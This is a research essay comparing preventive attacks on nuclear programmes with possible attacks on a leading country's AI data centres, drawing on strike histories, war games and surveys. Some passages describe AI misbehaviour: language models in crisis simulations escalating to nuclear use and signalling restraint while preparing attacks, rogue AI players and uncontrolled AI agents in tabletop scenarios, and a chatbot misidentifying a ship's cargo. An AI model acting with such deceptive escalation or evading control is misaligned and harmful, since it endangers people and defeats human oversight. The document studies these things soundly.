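Several states have attacked a rival's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. These attacks are the closest historical match for the danger of preventive attack that AI might create. A country that wants a bomb needs either plutonium, which it makes in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which it usually makes in a centrifuge plant. Rival states can often detect the project years before it produces a weapon, and may be able to bomb or sabotage the facilities in that time. The Soviet Union had no such option against the American atomic monopoly.

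### Which programmes other states attacked

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted consideration as serious if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised an attack, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

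In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann lists more than a dozen attacks since 1941, most of them part of a larger war. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in Norway because they thought Germany's bomb programme depended on it. A British commando raid failed in 1942, and the plant lost only a few months of production after an air raid with hundreds of bombs in 1943. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station several times during their war in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear plants in 1991. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two peacetime strikes by then, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

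Governments have considered attacking nuclear programmes in several other cases. The United States considered striking China and North Korea, South Korea considered striking North Korea, Egypt considered striking Israel, and the Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa. India and Pakistan each considered striking the other. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute.

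Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had already fought each other, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. In 2020 another team reran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier fighting. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

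They also found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and that fear of international condemnation made no apparent difference. Some of the cases seem to conflict with this. By Fuhrmann's own account, the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush expected "severe blowback" and declined, so Israel bombed it instead. The expected consequences can evidently stop one government while another, more afraid of the target's programme, goes ahead, and an average across cases would hide that effect. None of the targets in the data had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the finding is no reason to discount the risk of retaliation for an attack on America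 or China.

The United States and China meet two of the three conditions, at least loosely, because they fought each other in Korea and their interests diverge. The third, regime type, makes an American attack on a Chinese AI programme seem more likely than the reverse. But Fuhrmann and Kreps attribute the effect of regime type to the attacker's fear that an unaccountable ruler would misuse the bomb, and the Chinese government might have a similar fear about the United States despite its elections.

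In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, because Iran had never fought an open war with Israel or the United States. That changed in October 2024, when Israel and Iran were attacking each other directly (Messmer 2024, *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*). Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites eight months later. This sequence fits their reasoning well, although one case can't confirm it.

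### Whether the danger grows as the bomb gets closer

These three factors help identify which programmes are in danger of attack, but not when. A later model by Bas and Coe deals with timing. In it, a programme has to pass through two stages, and the state watching it gets only occasional intelligence about which stage it has reached. As in their earlier model, that state waits to attack until the programme seems about to succeed.

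In this model, the watcher grows more suspicious the longer it goes without news. Suppose a programme has a 20% chance each year of reaching the second stage, and from then on a 10% chance each year of producing a bomb. A watcher that knew the programme was in the first stage, and has learned nothing since, should put the chance that it is now in the second at 18% after one year and 52% after four. The watcher may eventually attack on suspicion alone, and the programme may still be in the first stage. A rival that can't see inside the leader's laboratories could make the same mistake about AI.

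In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe tested the model on a corrected and extended version of Fuhrmann and Kreps's data. They added the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the raid on Syria, and dropped American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 that were meant as punishment. They counted a programme as close to success if the most pessimistic date in the likely range of American intelligence estimates was four years away or less.

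Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that, in peacetime, the chance of an attack was about 6% when a programme seemed less than four years from success and 1.9% when it seemed further away. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely in the closer cases. The data cover 219 observations but only 22 programmes, so these are probably chances per year. If so, the early years still carry substantial risk, because a programme that spent ten years far from success would have a 17% chance of being attacked in that time. If it survived, it would have a 22% chance of being attacked over the next four years, as it neared success.

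Sobek, Foster and Robison studied all kinds of military conflict, not only strikes on nuclear plants, and found that the closer a state gets to the bomb, the greater its risk of attack, especially over territory. The risk drops sharply once the state has the bomb, though not below that of states that never tried to get one. The claim about AI implies the same pattern. Part of the pattern may instead arise because a state that expects an attack has good reason to speed up its programme.

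Using a wider definition, Lawfare reports many more attacks on nuclear programmes, 70 since 1942, with assassinations the most common method, ahead of air strikes and sabotage. Most governments that acted therefore seem to have preferred methods they could deny, as Root's model of mutual sabotage would suggest for AI. Horschig finds in *Turning a Blind Eye* that preventive attacks became more frequent between 1942 and 2023.

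### China before 1964

Declassified records summarised by the National Security Archive (2001) show that President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear plants and raiding them with covert paramilitary teams. American officials discussed preventive action with Taiwan, which could have supplied the saboteurs. One option was to use tactical nuclear weapons. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) is the fullest account of the episode.

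Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack because he thought a Chinese bomb would change little. He reasoned that America could destroy China, and that even a Chinese force of intercontinental missiles would not remove what he called the "basic asymmetry". He expected China to keep probing its borders and supporting revolutionaries much as before. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received Johnson's study favourably, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).

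In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let the test happen than attack without provocation. But they would look closely at striking China's nuclear plants if they went to war with China for another reason. They knew their last chance to prevent the test was passing, and let it go because they did not think the bomb would be decisive. A rival that took the same view of AI would have no reason to attack, however good its opportunity.

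### Osirak in 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. Iraq was years from a bomb. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains that Israel struck then because the reactor would soon start up, after which bombing it could release radiation.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led it to start a covert weapons programme. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. So Israel may have replaced a moderate danger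 with a larger one that it couldn't see.

Fuhrmann and Kreps count France's refusal to help Iraq rebuild as an indirect benefit of the raid. More generally, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* argues that a well-aimed attack may halt a programme for a time, but that if the target already has advanced nuclear skills, an attack may make it try harder and hide its work better.

### Stuxnet

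The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz until security researchers discovered it in 2010. It altered the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings, and probably destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

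The attackers had little reason to wait until the last moment, and they acted while Iran was still years from a bomb. In Bas and Coe's model, a state watching a rival's programme waits to put off the losses of war, and it attacks sooner if those losses fall far enough. Sabotage that the victim may mistake for faulty equipment exposes the attacker to very small losses. The theory suggests that a rival able to slow down an AI company in this way will start early and keep going.

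### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. Iran had enriched a large stock of uranium to 60%, most of the way to the roughly 90% preferred for bombs. Israel's government said that Iran could have a bomb within months, but American intelligence chiefs had testified in March that Iran was not building one. After the 12-day war, an early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon estimated one to two years.

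The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 (Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026), eight months after the first war ended. In August, experts described the main sites as badly damaged but thought that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs if it were processed further (Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026). In late October, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that he saw no evidence of repairs at the damaged sites (Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026).

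By that measure the strikes have done better than Fuhrmann and Kreps expected in 2012, when they thought Iran could rebuild relatively quickly. Sixteen months after the first strikes, Iran apparently had not rebuilt. But outsiders now know much less about its programme. Before the war, IAEA inspectors could put Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms. A year later they still could not inspect the sites affected by the 2025 war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Grossi said in July that he believed the uranium was still there.

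### Did the attackers wait for the last workable moment?

| Programme | Progress at the time | Wider war? | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–44 | Far from a bomb | Yes | Raids, bombing and sabotage |
| China, 1964 | A month from its first test | No | Considered an attack and decided against it |
| Iraq, 1981 | Reactor not yet running | Not with Israel | Israel bombed the reactor |
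| Iraq, 1991 | On the threshold | Yes | America bombed many plants |
| Syria, 2007 | Reactor not yet running | No | Israel bombed the reactor |
| Iran, to 2010 | Years from a bomb | No | Sabotage by software |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Uranium nearly ready, no known bomb | Open conflict with Israel since 2024 | Israel and America bombed the sites |

If the last workable moment means the last months before a finished weapon, the prediction fits the cases poorly. Only Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2025 were close to that point, and the United States attacked Iraq in response to its invasion of Kuwait. Bas and Coe themselves classify Osirak, Bushehr and the Syrian reactor as far from success when they were attacked.

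The prediction fits these cases better if it refers to the last moment before an attack becomes much harder or would have worse consequences. Israel hit the Iraqi and Syrian reactors shortly before they could start up. This matches the version of the bargaining illustration in which the rival strikes years before the shift in power because hardening will soon reduce its chances of success. On this reading, an attack on an AI leader would be most likely just before the leader finished protecting its data centres or copying its models to safer places.

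Iran fits neither version well. Around 2012 Israeli leaders warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", because it was moving centrifuges into a plant under a mountain. Israel let that deadline pass and attacked 13 years later, after its raids in 2024 had weakened Iran's air defences and its war in Lebanon had weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah. American bombers could also hit more deeply buried targets than Israeli ones could. Such windows can therefore reopen. A country leading in AI might survive its most exposed year and become vulnerable again later, for instance if another war used up its interceptors.

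### Weak targets and missing cases

There have been few attacks, and Israel carried out both of the peacetime bombings before 2025, so one country's fears and habits strongly influence what looks like a general pattern. Reclassifying two or three cases could change the percentages considerably, although Bas and Coe report that their results hold under several such changes.

Nearly all the targets were much weaker than their attackers. *Unfair fights*, a study of early-stage programmes, suggests that this is not a coincidence. It finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the initial gap in power is larger, and that a rising state about to draw level is not particularly at risk. A strong state can expect to beat a weak one with few losses. If this is right, the nuclear record greatly overstates the danger of preventive attack between America and China, and may be a better guide to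 what either might do to a small country with an ambitious AI programme.

There is a little evidence about nuclear-armed targets. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear plants during their 1969 border conflict, five years after China's first nuclear test, but did not attack. In 1991 Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor. They missed by a wide margin, and Israel did not retaliate. So a nuclear arsenal does not always deter attacks on a country's facilities, at least once a war has started and the attacker has little left to lose.

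The data also leave out threats that worked. They omit governments that never started a programme because they feared an attack, and when a government gave up its programme under pressure, the other side can appear to have shown restraint. Bas and Coe assume that Washington seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003, the year Libya abandoned its programme. In the transparent case that Debs and Monteiro describe, the threat of force would prevent both the weapon and the attack, so the data would record neither.

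### How data centres differ from nuclear plants

Data centres are easier to find than many nuclear plants. The United States failed to find some of Iraq's facilities in 1991, and Iran kept an enrichment plant near Qom secret until 2009. But the contents of a data centre are harder to assess. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, while nobody has a comparable way to measure another country's unreleased models.

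Iraq and Syria each depended on one reactor, so a single raid could stop the work there. Fuhrmann listed six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy. American companies have spread their AI chips over many more sites, and even the largest site holds only a small share of them.

Recovery could also be quick. Suppose an attack destroys 80% of the leader's AI chips when its suppliers are on course to double its stock within a year. If the chip plants keep working and the new chips have buildings and electricity, the leader regains its old stock in about ten months. After two years it has 80% of the chips it would otherwise have had, which puts it only four months behind schedule. In the earlier illustration, a raid that did the attacker as much harm as a war had to delay the leader by at least three years to be worthwhile. But a rival that trails by only three to seven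 months might catch up during a ten-month interruption.

An attacker that wanted a delay of years would do better to hit chip plants than data centres. Chip plants are few and slow to replace, so they resemble the heavy-water plant in Norway more than data centres do.

Trained models resemble Iran's enriched uranium in that large, vulnerable facilities produce both, and both may survive the destruction of those facilities. But a company can copy a model to another continent in hours, whereas Iran has only one stock of uranium and risks revealing its location whenever trucks arrive to move it.

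Civilian use has not protected nuclear plants from attack. Bushehr was a power station, and Osirak was a research reactor under IAEA safeguards. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations because of the radiation they could release. Data centres have no such special protection, although the general rules against attacking civilian property apply to them. One data centre may serve an intelligence agency, a bank and several hospitals, so destroying it could harm many people unconnected to the military programme. Destroying it would not spread radiation, however, so an attacker would not need to strike before it began operating, as Israel believed it had to with the Osirak reactor.

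## War games, simulations and survey experiments

No government has had to decide whether to bomb another country's AI data centres, so researchers have put people in invented versions of that situation and recorded what they do. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, said in an interview with the institution that a war game has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. The players usually act as officials. They hear about a crisis and decide what to do, and a facilitator tells them what happens next.

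A game can show which options people notice and which arguments persuade them. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, argue that games suit problems whose important factors nobody has yet identified. For instance, if the designers expect a team playing China to either bomb or wait, a single run could reveal a third option, such as sabotaging American power stations.

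Games are a poor guide to how likely an attack is. Even if a game copied reality perfectly and nobody attacked in six runs, the true chance of an attack could still be as high as 39% (at the 95% confidence level). More runs would reduce that uncertainty, but the players would still know that nobody will die, and they would still be there to play a game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) warn that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. That bias would make attacks look more likely than they are.

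### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's Day After AGI is the largest series of games about advanced AI. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that the centre has run hundreds of these simulations. In each two-hour session, which needs no preparation, 10 to 16 players discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the national security scenarios they act as the president's most senior advisers, and after the first discussion they get news that usually makes the crisis worse.

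The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to the question of preventive attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. The players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a threshold it says amounts to AGI.

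Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. The size of the advantage they expected also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues list action to counter China's progress among their main findings, but not an attack on its AI programme.

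These discussions support one part of the claim about the lag, that a government will take large risks to stop a lead only if it expects the lead to become decisive. They are a poor test of the rest of the claim because all the players advised the American president and nobody played China, so no team could decide to attack the United States. The exercise also did not test the lag between reaching AGI and fielding weapons. The 12 months set in every run was the time China needed to reach AGI.

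Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times with 50 players: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The scenario is relevant to sabotage, though it did not test the lag either.

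The players said that if China had carried out the cyberattack, it would be an act of war, and America should respond assertively enough to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If uncontrolled AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to contain it. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. Players also leaned towards more aggressive responses when they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. So a rival that sabotaged data centres because it expected to avoid blame would be taking a bigger risk than it might think, especially if the sabotage killed people. China could also be blamed for an accident.

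RAND's other published scenarios are further from the subject. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) deals with biological threats.

### Games in which players can attack

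In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, players have used force to stop another country's AI programme. Usually, four teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and large technology companies. The developers based their conclusions on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to keep the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The developers say this concern has grown over time.

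This is the most direct evidence from any of the games that a lead can provoke an attack. The timing also fits the claim, because the attackers moved before the leader had deployed its most powerful systems. But the facilitators described a pattern they noticed and gave no count, so "sometimes" could mean two games or 20. They also didn't separate missile strikes from blockades, or compare games with a short lag to games with a long one.

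Much can depend on the person running a war game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, a mix of former officials, academics and AI researchers. After the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. A race over AI could plausibly lead to war this way, without anyone bombing an American data centre. But the moderator made the connection, so the episode is evidence of what the game's designers expect China to do, not of what a team playing China chose.

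Other groups have run tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is an account of one afternoon's exercise by a participant who played a rogue AI. The other roles, in a group of about a dozen players, included an American president, his chief of staff and a single representative of everyone working on AI safety.

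In another session, the organisers changed the usual set-up so that China was competent, alarmed about human extinction and unwilling to accept American dominance of AI. The AI systems won easily. In an earlier session with a similarly alarmed and competent American government, humans had won by agreeing to pause development. A participant in both sessions concluded that China had much less leverage than the United States. If that is right, a government can recognise and fear a rival's lead but have no good way to stop it. However, these are anecdotes from single afternoons, and neither session was designed to compare different lags.

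In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas record a Hoover Institution game that they ran between August 2023 and November 2024 with players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. China and the United States are close to conflict over Taiwan, and the players must decide how to use a new AI tool. The game did not test whether a lead in AI would provoke an attack, because the AI is a tool available during the crisis and not its cause.

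Jacquelyn Schneider's games also show how quickly such scenarios become outdated. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article by a journalist who played in one, notes that the AI capabilities in the "May 2026" scenario felt futuristic when Schneider began running the games. A player today would bring different assumptions, which makes it hard to compare early runs with later ones.

### Crises played by language models

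Language models can play many more war games than busy officials can. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. One of the imaginary countries has better technology but weaker conventional forces. It loosely resembles a country that leads in AI software but has not yet fielded new weapons, although Payne based the two countries' profiles on the Cold War.

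Both models move at the same time. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts what its opponent will do, and then chooses a public signal and a private action. The two need not match, so a model can promise restraint while preparing to attack. The 30 available actions range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaces a model's choice with a more violent action, without telling the opponent that it was an accident.

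Payne ran 21 games with a total of 329 turns. By League and Dawson's account, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Large strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none withdrew or accommodated its opponent. This matters when using such games to study preventive war. In bargaining theory the leader keeps the peace by making concessions, so models that never concede will fight in cases where people might have settled.

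Payne's most relevant result for the lag is the effect of deadlines, which 12 of the games included. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. It seemed passive in open-ended crises, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when running out of time meant defeat. A rival that reached its last workable chance to attack might change in the same way. But the games compare having a deadline with having none, so they don't show whether a deadline one year away is more dangerous than one six years away. The result also rests on a small number of games.

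League and Dawson used a different set-up and got very different results. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries face a crisis over a border. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They again avoided war when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons.

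They ran each version only a few times. They also let the models describe any move, whereas Payne gave them a list, so they can't tell whether the list or the assigned goals explain the difference between the two studies. Other researchers blame the models' training texts, which contain much more about deterrence and coercion than about calming a crisis. Whatever the cause, adding one instruction turned a peaceful outcome into nuclear war. The wording of the task could just as easily lead to a simulated attack on a data centre.

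There are other reasons not to treat a model as a substitute for a president. A model has no country to lose and no army that might refuse its orders. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of models and human experts in a simulated US-China crisis. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by the framing of the scenario. Payne's own results may not describe current models well, because developers have since replaced all the models Payne tested. Simulations of this kind are more useful for finding faults in a game before people play it.

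### What survey respondents would authorise

Surveys lack the discussion that makes a war game interesting, but they can reach many more people. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023. They used a conjoint experiment, randomly varying a proposed military strike's weapon, expected number of civilian deaths and likely effectiveness to separate the effect of each on public support.

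Civilian deaths affected support the most. But when strikes had the same expected deaths and effectiveness, respondents preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster bombs, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often chose a strike with a weapon they preferred even when that strike was less effective or would kill more people. Allison and colleagues also cite research showing that public opinion can change politicians' views and make officers wary of recommending force.

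If these preferences carry over to AI, an American president who wanted to stop a Chinese programme would find it easiest to win public support for a cyberattack. The survey was about weapons in general, not AI, and it covered only Americans, so it doesn't show what the Chinese public would accept or how much the Chinese government would care about the public's views.

Two small studies dealt directly with a strike over AI. In a pilot study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, 42 members of the forum's Telegram channel estimated the chances of various agreements between the United States and China. About half of them first read a scenario in which they were the American president. In the scenario, China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and China plans to give the AI control of Chinese systems, including the armed forces, within days or weeks. No further reliable intelligence will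 arrive in time, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike with every available capability.

Of those who read the scenario, 38% (about eight people) authorised the strike. With so few respondents, the true figure for similar readers could easily be anywhere between 20% and 60%. The scenario also favoured a yes: every adviser supported the strike, nobody offered an alternative, and China's possible nuclear response was not mentioned. Most respondents still refused. However, the threat was only days or weeks away, so the scenario involved almost no lag.

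A later pair of experiments had 39 and 40 respondents in the United States, and one included a similar strike scenario. This time 90% of conservatives authorised the attack, compared with 20% of liberals. If about half the respondents read the scenario and they were evenly split politically, those percentages would mean nine of ten conservatives and two of ten liberals. Even with so few people, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the true size of the gap is very uncertain. The result suggests that the politics of whoever is in office could matter as much as the military balance.

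The same respondents strongly agreed that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI. Their agreement averaged above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 in both experiments, and liberals and conservatives hardly differed. People who say in a survey that they favour international control of AI may therefore also be willing to bomb a country that seems about to control it alone. One reader objected that most people would reject a single country's sole control of almost anything, which makes the high scores weaker evidence of support for cooperation.

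### An experiment on the lag itself

None of these games and surveys compared a short lag with a long one. An experiment to compare them would have teams play the rival's government. Half would learn that the leader needs one year to field decisive weapons, and the other half that it needs six years. Within each half, some teams would get clear evidence of what the leader's models can do, and the others would get conflicting intelligence reports.

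The designers would have to keep everything else the same, including both countries' nuclear forces, the protection around the leader's data centres and the rival's chances of stealing the software or catching up. They would also need the whole shift in power to arrive at the end of the lag in every game. If it arrived gradually, the six-year teams would face a slower decline as well as a longer wait, and the designers couldn't tell which had changed the teams' behaviour.

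Teams would play one year at a time, so researchers could record when and how each attacked. Teams with a six-year lag would have more turns to attack, so researchers would need to compare the chance of attack per year as well as the total. Bargaining theory predicts that if the data centres stay exposed, teams will wait until near the end of either lag. If Bas and Coe are right, teams with clear evidence should also attack later than teams with conflicting reports, which might strike too early or miss their chance.

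Such an experiment would be large but possible. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% attack rate from a 30% one, researchers would need about 62 teams for each lag, or 124 altogether. RAND has run more sessions than that, though with many scenarios. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tried something like the other half of the design in early 2023, when it ran crisis simulations for *Algorithmic Stability* that varied what experienced players knew about a rival's AI.

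The right players would be harder to find. Senior Chinese officials are unlikely to take part in a Western experiment about attacking the United States, so Americans or other foreigners would probably have to play them. These players' choices would mostly show how they think Chinese leaders behave.

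## How rivals have responded to the American lead so far

China's leaders have had about four years to react to an American lead. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, China has tried to catch up by almost every means short of force, and it has not attacked an American AI facility. This is a limited test of whether a lead provokes preventive attack, because it involves only one serious rival and a software gap of a few months.

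### American efforts to keep the lead

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that in certain technologies America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department barred Chinese buyers from getting the best AI chips, or the machines for making them, without a licence. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just under the limits, and a year later the department extended the rules to cover those.

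President Trump has both loosened and tightened these controls. In December 2025 he agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than it could legally get before, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. Janet Egan and James Sanders argued that such sales threatened a key American advantage, according to *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank CNAS's work on Chinese AI. But the licensed chips were still not shipping in September (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

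Chips also reach China illegally. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have arrived this way, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If they were all H100s, which need about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, that would be roughly a million chips, or 13 times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. The true scale was still unknown in early December, even after Nvidia's Jensen Huang had testified to Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Licensing has had problems too. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office looked empty and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

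Until November, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, so the rule's main effects are still to come.

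American export controls on chips push China slightly towards Japan's position in 1941, after America cut off its oil. The comparison is loose because an oil reserve runs down, whereas chips already in China keep working and Chinese factories are making more, so the controls slow China down without setting a date by which it would be helpless. Controls on chipmaking machines are closer to an oil embargo. Egan and Michelle Nie argue in CNAS's digest for tightening them, since they limit what China can make for years ahead. Tightening them might well protect the American lead, but it would also weaken China's best reason to be patient, which is its expectation of catching up.

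### What China has done

China has replaced many of the chips it can no longer buy. According to Mills, Chinese manufacturers had 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. These figures overstate China's technical progress, because its chips are individually weaker and Nvidia lost some of those sales because of American rules.

Chinese companies have also copied American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Researchers at CNAS call this practice "adversarial distillation" and regard it as a way around the chip shortage. It is hard to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation,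 since Chinese laboratories also publish original research.

There has also been ordinary theft. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. For a rival a few months behind, theft and distillation are far cheaper than war and may close much of the gap.

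Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so anyone, including the Pentagon, can download them. A government that regarded those models as potentially decisive weapons would probably stop this. But the companies also have a commercial motive, because they lack the chips to serve customers worldwide and free models help them win users despite that.

China has forced Washington to back down at least once. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. Both governments suspended these measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

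China's official defence budget has grown by about 7% a year since 2021, with no sign of an emergency increase after the American lead in AI became widely visible. The budget omits some military spending and doesn't show how much goes to AI, so a secret crash programme is possible. China's nuclear build-up is much faster, but it began before ChatGPT was released.

China has prepared for sabotage. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The intrusions probably have more to do with Taiwan than with AI, but the same access could be used to cut power to data centres.

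Iran is the only country known to have hit American companies' data centres. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. It was retaliating in that war, not trying to stop a shift in power over AI. Still, the attacks showed that a weaker state can hit data centres near its borders, which matters if American companies put more of their computing in the Gulf.

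### A near-clash over a Chinese ship

The United States nearly used force against a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026. An intelligence report had described the ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). American forces prepared to intercept it. They called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

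The United States was ready to board a nuclear power's ship to stop a suspected weapons programme because of an error in an intelligence report. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), a commentary in The Intercept, presents the incident as a danger that the AI industry has ignored. The balance of power in AI did not cause the incident, but it is relevant to preventive attack because it shows that a government was ready to act on false evidence. A government trying to judge a rival's unreleased AI models would usually have less evidence than a description of a ship's cargo.

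### The 2026 summits

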